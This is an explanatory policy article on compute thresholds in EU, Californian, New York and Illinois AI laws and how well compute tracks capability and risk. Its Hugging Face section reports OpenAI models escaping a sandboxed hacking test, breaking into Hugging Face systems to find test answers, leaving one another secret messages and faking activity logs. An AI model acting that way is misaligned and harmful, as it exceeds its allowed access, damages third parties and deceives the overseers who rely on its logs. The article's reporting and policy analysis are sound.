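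Because the rule uses a fraction, the more compute a model took to train, the more a company can use to modify it before becoming a provider. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 to train. That is more than a third of the original amount, so the company becomes a provider. It would not become one by using the same amount to modify Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a company could use more than 10^25 operations to modify Llama without crossing this threshold.

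A fraction is suitable for testing whether the result is still essentially the same model, but less suitable for measuring added danger, since a small amount of training can teach a capable model something harmful or remove its safeguards. The Commission accepted this limitation to spare smaller companies. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances."

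### California combines compute with revenue

California's legislature first passed a compute threshold in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A version fine-tuned by someone else would have counted as a separate model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training, build in a way to shut the model down, and undergo outside audits.

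Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*). He then convened the working group for which Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much narrower law.

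SB 53 kept the 10^26 line but made it the entrance to two tiers. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer." If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer." These three companies are invented:

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue last year | Position under SB 53 |
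|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^25 | $50 billion | Not covered |
| B | 1.1 × 10^26 | $400 million | Frontier developer |
| C | 1.1 × 10^26 | $600 million | Large frontier developer |

The committee's September analysis sets out the duties of each tier. When company B releases a model, it must publish a basic transparency report listing the model's release date, intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its safety staff are legally protected if they report serious dangers.

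Company C has all of these duties and several more. It must publish, follow and review every year a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft. In its transparency reports, it must summarize its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

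SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own safety methods and sets no required level of safety for models. The state checks whether the developer follows those methods, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million. That is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the main burdens of crossing the threshold are paperwork and publicity.

The bill originally used compute alone. In July 2025 the committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and by September the threshold was $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance but a poor one for the danger its models pose. A new company with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a model as powerful as any on the market and still be in the lighter tier.

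### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that first passed the legislature applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. That test would have covered a heavily funded company with no revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced it with California's two tiers.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of safety practices at frontier AI companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's threshold definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York. A developer that crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations is therefore subject to all three laws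 if it does business in each state.

The laws differ more in their duties than in their thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The Illinois act also requires large developers to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

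*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three appear deliberately coordinated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. A shared threshold spares companies from tracking three different numbers, but if 10^26 is a poor choice, the error affects all three states' laws.

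### What counts toward the total?

Courts had to decide whether blotter paper counts as LSD and whether one dealer's sales count against another. AI laws raise similar questions about which calculations count toward a compute threshold, because developers perform many that help produce a model but aren't part of its main training run.

The main training run, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text or other data. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning on smaller, more specialized data, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from scores. They may also use models to write synthetic training data. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the cumulative compute total, and the Commission's guidelines add detail. The state laws count the original training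 run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications," in the words of the Illinois text.

| Use of compute | EU, for the 10^25 line | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | No explicit rule |
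| Synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Safety testing | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | No explicit rule |

The European rule for rejected samples can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer uses a dense model with 400 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then keeps the best trillion to train a new model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this takes 8 × 10^24 operations. If training the new model takes another 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If the developer had to count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 3.8 × 10^24. If it used a similar public data set instead, it would not have to count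 the operations used to generate it.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer often can't tell it apart from other text on the internet. It excludes failed experiments because it counts only compute that improves the model directly, even though those experiments may teach the company's researchers how to train a better model. The guidelines also exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores attempts during reinforcement learning. But if a developer merges two models by averaging their parameters, the training of both counts.

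For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission uses a simpler method that includes only operations that directly contribute to changing the model's parameters. Under either method, a fast, low-precision operation counts the same as a slower, more precise one.

The state laws leave room for disagreement because they lack some of the rules for counting compute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating data is not part of a "training run" and that it is therefore still below the 10^26 threshold.

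Later training counts toward the total in both systems. A company might release a model after 8 × 10^25 operations and use another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning over the following year, which would put the model over the state threshold. Small crack sales can add up in the same way, but AI developers keep records of their computing, so the total shouldn't have to depend on a witness's memory.

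California's law is more lenient than drug conspiracy law about other people's contributions. The committee's summary defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. On that wording, if a company lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model, the computing power used by the original developer does not count toward the second company's total. In a drug conspiracy case, a court can sometimes hold a small seller responsible for everything the group sold.

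None of these thresholds counts inference, the computing needed to run a finished model. Ansari criticizes the European and federal thresholds for leaving it out, because a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer.

### Parameter counts and DeepSeek-V3

Some of the same laws refer to the number of parameters, though none imposes duties on that basis alone. The 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as having, among other features, at least tens of billions of parameters. The AI Act's recitals suggest that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the first item is the number of parameters.

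The Commission preferred compute for its own test because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. Of the eight models with roughly a billion parameters that it checked, the largest took the least compute to train. That model had 3.8 billion parameters but was the only one below 10^23 operations, because its developer had used just 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest had only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

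Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem, because they have two parameter counts. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula gives very different results depending on which count goes in:

With all parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

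With active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all of the model's parameters gives a result six times the European threshold. The formula counts only active parameters, so the correct result is a third of the threshold.

The larger figure is also physically impossible. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours of training. Even if every chip had run constantly at its theoretical peak of almost 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second, the total would have been only about 2 × 10^25 operations.

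A hurried reader of the Commission's guidelines could still make the mistake of counting all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones. The guidelines define the formula's first term as the "total number of model parameters," but they offer the formula only for some dense models, in which the total and active counts are the same. For other designs, developers should count the operations the model performs on each pass through the data, which leads to the smaller figure. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research center, discusses how hard estimating compute can be for complex designs and calls for standard methods.

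Based on pretraining compute alone, the law does not presume that DeepSeek-V3 poses systemic risk. Later training or private synthetic data would have to triple the total compute to change that. The Commission could still designate the model, but would have to consider how many parameters it has. Annex XIII does not specify whether to count total or active parameters, and neither did the 2023 order, whose test was tens of billions of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 meets that test on either count, but Trinity Large, with 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, arguably meets it only on the total count.

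### Where the numbers came from

The Commission's lower figure has the clearest derivation. The Commission started from the billion parameters mentioned in the Act and looked at how much compute developers typically use to train models of that size. A draft had proposed 10^22 operations, based partly on models that universities and nonprofits had trained for research. The Commission decided that these were not representative of the models the Act was meant to cover, so it excluded them and raised the figure to 10^23.

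Recital 111 justifies using compute for the higher threshold because it was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act took effect, but it does not explain the choice of 10^25. The number may reflect the state of the industry in 2023, when outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4 and few other models, which suits a law aimed at models that match the most advanced ones. House members working on the drug bill used a similar method in 1986 when they asked what quantities traffickers at each level were likely to control.

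The 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time, so it would have applied mainly to the next generation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three state laws use the same figure. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the order was no longer in force and the figure was almost two years old. Using a familiar number made it easier for states to agree with one another, but none of their definitions gives a reason for treating 10^26 operations as the point where a model could cause a catastrophe.

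## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute can do more. By 2023 there was good evidence that they could. Researchers had found that, for a given design and training method, more compute lowered a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by a predictable amount. These relationships are called scaling laws. Models with a lower loss usually did better at other tasks too.

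### The argument for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) linked compute to risk in three steps, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. It will probably also have more users, who rely on it more heavily, so its failures matter more. The connection weakens along the way, and they called compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

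The advantages of training compute as a measure are mostly practical. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler valued compute because developers know it before training. A data center operator can also check the total without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a threshold on it spares small companies. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the law generally gets a weaker model.

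Capability tests would track danger better than compute but come too late, so Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get official attention and thorough testing, and the test results would determine which safety measures the developer had to take.

Congress gave drug weight a much larger role than a compute filter has, because weight alone fixed the minimum sentence. If a compute filter catches a harmless model, the developer runs some tests and files some reports. But a dangerous model below the filter may go untested, so nobody learns that the filter missed it. The argument for compute therefore holds only if dangerous models can rarely be trained with little compute.

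### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold. Small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

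Comparing the models' parameter counts exaggerates the problem for a compute threshold. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the short formula, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute. Even so, ranking the two models by compute would place Falcon, the less capable model, above Llama.

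Hooker gave several reasons for results like these. Developers had learned to remove duplicates and poor text from their training data, so models could learn as much from less data. They had also found better training methods, and ways to get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could say whether 10^25 or 10^26 was the right threshold. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorized personal data, get worse as models grow but already occur in models far below either threshold.

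Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. Both sides agree that compute measures risk poorly, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide which models get a closer look. The answer depends on how many dangerous models a compute threshold misses.

Governor Newsom raised the same worry when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). SB 53 kept the same 10^26 threshold, but the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California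 SB 53*, 2025).

### Anthropic's disclosure

The argument was hard to settle in 2024 because leading companies kept their training compute secret. Anthropic released part of the missing information on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had led the 2020 study of scaling laws that helped persuade people to watch compute.

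凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more detail on a statement made the same day by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models took. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and said compute was therefore a weaker guide to the pace of the frontier than people had expected, though still essential for research.

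According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the low figure includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws also count. Leaving out later stages of training therefore doesn't explain why the figure is low.

The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post that training Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic could release the most capable model yet, trained with less compute than that, without having to publish a report on it.

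A compute threshold also favors efficient developers. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, one with 8 × 10^25 operations and the other with 1.2 × 10^26. Only the less efficient company has legal duties, though both models pose the same risk to the public. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

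### How quickly does a fixed number go out of date?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. They combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. They then assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wants the same capability a year later can therefore divide its compute by:

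e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years). If a model only just crosses California's threshold today, a model at the European threshold could match its capabilities about 15 months later.

The rate itself is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of Meta's models, which gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year. Their full range ran from no improvement at all to a factor of 50. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference over a few years:

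| Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 10^26 |
| 2 times | 40 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 4 times | 20 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 20 times | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^22 |

President Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, about three years before Anthropic's disclosure. If efficiency has improved by a factor of more than about 2.2 a year since then, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained at the 10^26 threshold while staying below even the European threshold.

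The method assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale. If large models gain more than small ones, small developers will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, whose low training compute doesn't include the work that went into the stronger model. Their scale measures performance on tests, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, not the ability to cause a catastrophe. These are good reasons to distrust any exact date, but the intervals for two of the three model families exclude zero improvement in efficiency.

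A compute threshold could be well placed when it becomes law and badly placed two years later. Cocaine weights did not have this problem. The five-gram threshold for crack was badly placed from the start, but it did not get worse, because five grams contained about as many doses in 2010 as in 1986.

It is less obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler noted that growing efficiency is a reason to lower it, since smaller training runs produce the same abilities. But regulators should raise it if tests show that models just above it are harmless, or if so many small companies cross it that the rules become a burden. The choice depends on the law's purpose. SB 53 targets a fixed amount of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so falling compute requirements are a reason to lower its threshold. The EU's presumption is meant to find models that match the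 most advanced ones, so its threshold should rise if the leading developers keep using more compute.

McCandlish expects AI to take over more algorithms research, which could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to how long any new compute threshold will last.

### Similar pretraining, very different abilities

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that compute thresholds count only pretraining compute. Later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent among the large models they knew of, so including it would have changed the total very little. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

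Kaplan's article has newer figures that make the same point. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means better prediction of text, and a higher index means better results on tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

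GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well after pretraining. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before it answers, and o1 scored far higher. GPT-4.5, the company's largest model when it came out, predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scored below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan used these figures to argue against limits based on loss alone, but they are as much of a problem for a threshold that mostly measures pretraining compute.

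The scale in Ho and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on it, and o1 scores 2.28 at its highest setting. With k at 0.168, a developer that relied on compute alone would need about 20 times as much compute to make up the difference, which is more than the gap between the European and American thresholds.

Progress also sped up when companies began to work this way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that growth sped up in April 2024. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models but doesn't prove that they were the cause.

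Some of o1's advantage comes from the compute it uses when someone runs the model. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a short answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14. If a user with a hard problem lets the model reason for 100,000 tokens, repeats this 100 times and keeps the best answer, the total is about 2 × 10^18. That is 10,000 times the compute of the short answer but only a five-millionth of 10^25 operations, and no threshold now in law counts any of it.

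Training therefore does not fix a model's abilities at a single level. Those abilities depend partly on how much its users are willing to spend, which neither the developer nor a regulator knows before training. A developer that tests a model on a small budget may also underestimate what a determined customer could get it to do.

Training compute still matters, because extra time to work on a problem helps only a model that can use it. A model that doesn't understand the problem may fail a hundred times in a row. Heavy use also costs money, so most people can't afford some abilities. But two models with the same training compute can now differ much more in what they can do than in 2023, when most models answered immediately.

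### Too many models above the line

A threshold can also become too broad. As chips improve and companies spend more, very large training runs become routine, and a law written for a handful of leading models starts to cover ordinary ones.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
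|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They began with the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. On these assumptions, the number of models that cross each compute threshold in a year is higher than the year before.

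The number of models that regulators must deal with could be quite different. Some of these models will never reach the European market, and others, such as some video generators, may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast also leaves out versions that other companies modify, and it draws on a database of only notable models.

If the forecast is about right, well over a hundred models will exceed a threshold meant for the most advanced. Most of them won't match the best models of 2028, so their developers will have good grounds to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission will have to read their arguments. But many will be more capable than anything available in 2023. Whether it is a mistake to cover them depends on whether the law is meant for the most advanced models of the time or for any model above a fixed level of danger.

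Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on some of the counts, because outsiders have to estimate compute for companies that don't publish it. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain, and after the disclosure tried a figure four times lower. That correction would put a model below the American threshold of 10^26 but leave it above the European threshold of 10^25. Overestimates of this size therefore distort the American count more than the European one, at least for the largest models.

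Their effect on the forecast is harder to work out. Kumar and Manning fitted their method to data that ended in 2023, so wrong guesses about later Claude models did not enter it directly. But they assumed that the largest training runs would take a certain share of all training compute. If those runs are smaller than expected, companies will have compute left over. They might use it for research or to serve customers, or they might train more mid-sized models, which could push the number of models above 10^25 past the forecast.

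### Did the number exclude the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, California's law failed to cover an incident that seemed to be the kind it was written for. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters off. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI concluded that they had been looking for the answers to the test. According to KQED, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the testing.

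*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes a state hearing on the attack on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

That could mean either of two things. SB 53 requires a report only if the model exceeds 10^26 operations and the event counts as a "critical safety incident." The statute recognizes four kinds:

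- unauthorized access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out such behavior.

Nobody reported a death or injury, or damage anywhere near the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. That rules out the first three, however much compute the models took. The fourth is closer, because the research nonprofit METR found that autonomous copies of the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but the state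 did not treat the incident as reportable.

McCandlish says the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on a compute threshold of 10^26 alone, but the public record suggests that the definition of harm mattered more. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That reason concerns the type of incident and would apply to a model of any size. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. SB 1047 also had a 10^26 threshold, so if he is right, the threshold was probably not the obstacle.

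The models' training compute may also have been too low for the law to require a report. Companies usually keep their training totals secret, and Mission Local's account of the hearing gives none for these models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she may have meant compute. Either way, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough to make the attack reportable under the state's reading of the law.

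The public would have learned little from a report anyway, because the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary, but only with anonymized and combined information.

This incident was reportable in the European Union, where developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, which counts a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt. The developer has five days to make a first report. The EU's broader definition of an incident probably made more difference than its lower compute threshold.

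California now proposes to widen its own definition. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, recommends that companies report more kinds of safety incidents. It also calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, regardless of how much compute they use.

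## Can developers stay below a compute threshold on purpose, and have they?

In federal crack cases, drug weights clustered just above the threshold, mostly because prosecutors gained from reaching it. An AI developer, by contrast, controls how much compute it uses and gains from staying below the threshold. The AI laws are too new to show how developers respond, but French employers have long faced a similar choice, and the chip maker Nvidia faced one after the United States limited exports to China in 2022.

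### Forty-nine employees

French employment law becomes much more demanding once a company has 50 employees. The company must set up a works council to represent its staff, with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the government monthly details of its labor contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax returns from 1995 to 2007 to study whether companies stayed small to avoid these duties. The returns covered about 2.2 million firms a year, and the main analysis used roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

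Company sizes usually follow a power law, in which each doubling in size reduces the number of firms by about the same proportion. France had more firms with 46 to 49 employees than this pattern predicts, and fewer with 50 to about 58. Above that size, the number of firms followed the power law again, but at a lower level. The United States had no similar excess of firms just below 50 employees. French firms were also more likely to stop growing at 49 employees. Twelve percent of firms that size had the same number the next year, compared with 4 percent of those with 47.

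Garicano and colleagues used the lower level beyond the gap to estimate how much the duties cost. In their model, a cost that rises with each worker multiplies the number of firms at any size beyond the gap by:

τ^(−(β − 1) ÷ (1 − θ))

τ is the cost of a worker to a firm above the threshold divided by the cost to a firm below it. β measures how steeply the number of firms falls with size, and θ measures how much output rises when a firm adds workers. With β at about 1.8 and θ at 0.8, they estimated τ at 1.023, so the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The formula gives about 0.91, which means roughly 9 percent fewer firms at each size above the threshold than the pattern among smaller firms predicts. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

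Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted a different model to the same pile-up. They found a one-time cost of about a year's average salary, followed by a payroll tax of only 0.04 percent. Removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent if the number of firms stayed the same. The pile-up is therefore good evidence that companies respond to the threshold, but much weaker evidence of how costly the duties are.

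Many of these firms may have under-reported their workforce rather than stayed small. The tax returns contain the number of employees that each company declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted the employees again from payroll records, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, and the pile-up at 49 disappeared. Around the threshold, the share of companies that had declared too few employees rose sharply, from about 50 to 70 percent. Careless counting would not explain why companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, companies with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that each declared exactly 49.

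Leaving workers out of the declared headcount carried little risk, because it did not affect a company's taxes. It also seems to have helped companies avoid works councils, since the share of companies with one jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49. Unions and employees could look up the declared headcount, but the legal headcount was difficult to calculate and not public.

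Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much. France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and payroll data gave them similar cost estimates. Employees at firms near the threshold also worked longer hours, which suggests that these firms were actually limiting hiring. But understating headcount could have the same effect, because it raises any average per worker. The evidence for misreporting is strong enough that a cluster of declared figures just below a threshold can't by itself show that companies changed their behavior.

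Some owners may have divided their businesses instead. When Garicano and colleagues combined subsidiaries into groups, the break at 50 became less pronounced. The break also appeared among independent firms, so dividing companies can't be the whole explanation.

### A chip built to fit the export limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips. A chip that fell short on either measure escaped the restriction. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, so the company offered Chinese customers a version called the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600 (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. It later added the H800 on the same principle. Hetzner (2023) reported that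 about $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake.

The export limit is the only plausible reason for the slower connection, which made the chip less useful for training large models and had no obvious commercial advantage.

The chips were legal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that they could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted, so it rewrote the rule in October 2023. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that connection speed would no longer affect whether a chip was restricted. The bureau added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area, to "preempt future workarounds." Exporters of certain chips just below the limits had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

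Under the new rules, the government also measures performance for a whole circuit board, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by putting several weaker chips on one board, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A company headquartered in China can't avoid them by buying through a foreign subsidiary either. Rhodium Group, a research firm, read the rewrite as a warning to chip designers that "the rules will catch up."

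In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy by agreeing to consider exports of some stronger chips to China case by case. A chip was eligible if it scored below 21,000 on the government's performance measure and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The performance limit in the earlier rules was 4,800. Designers could now design chips to fit under the new limits too.

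### What room does a developer have?

Unlike a chip's connection speed, which is a property of a finished product, training compute adds up over months from many activities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines methods that reduce this total while keeping a model's capabilities, and how the law treats them. The paper cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the European threshold encourages providers to get models under it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

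The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to stop training early. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations is below the European threshold, and its developer has broken no rule. The systemic-risk duties would apply to the model only if the European Commission designated it.

A developer can also choose a favorable way of counting. The state laws' counting rules have gaps and the European guidelines allow a 30 percent margin, so a company whose total is close to the threshold may be able to defend an estimate on either side of it.

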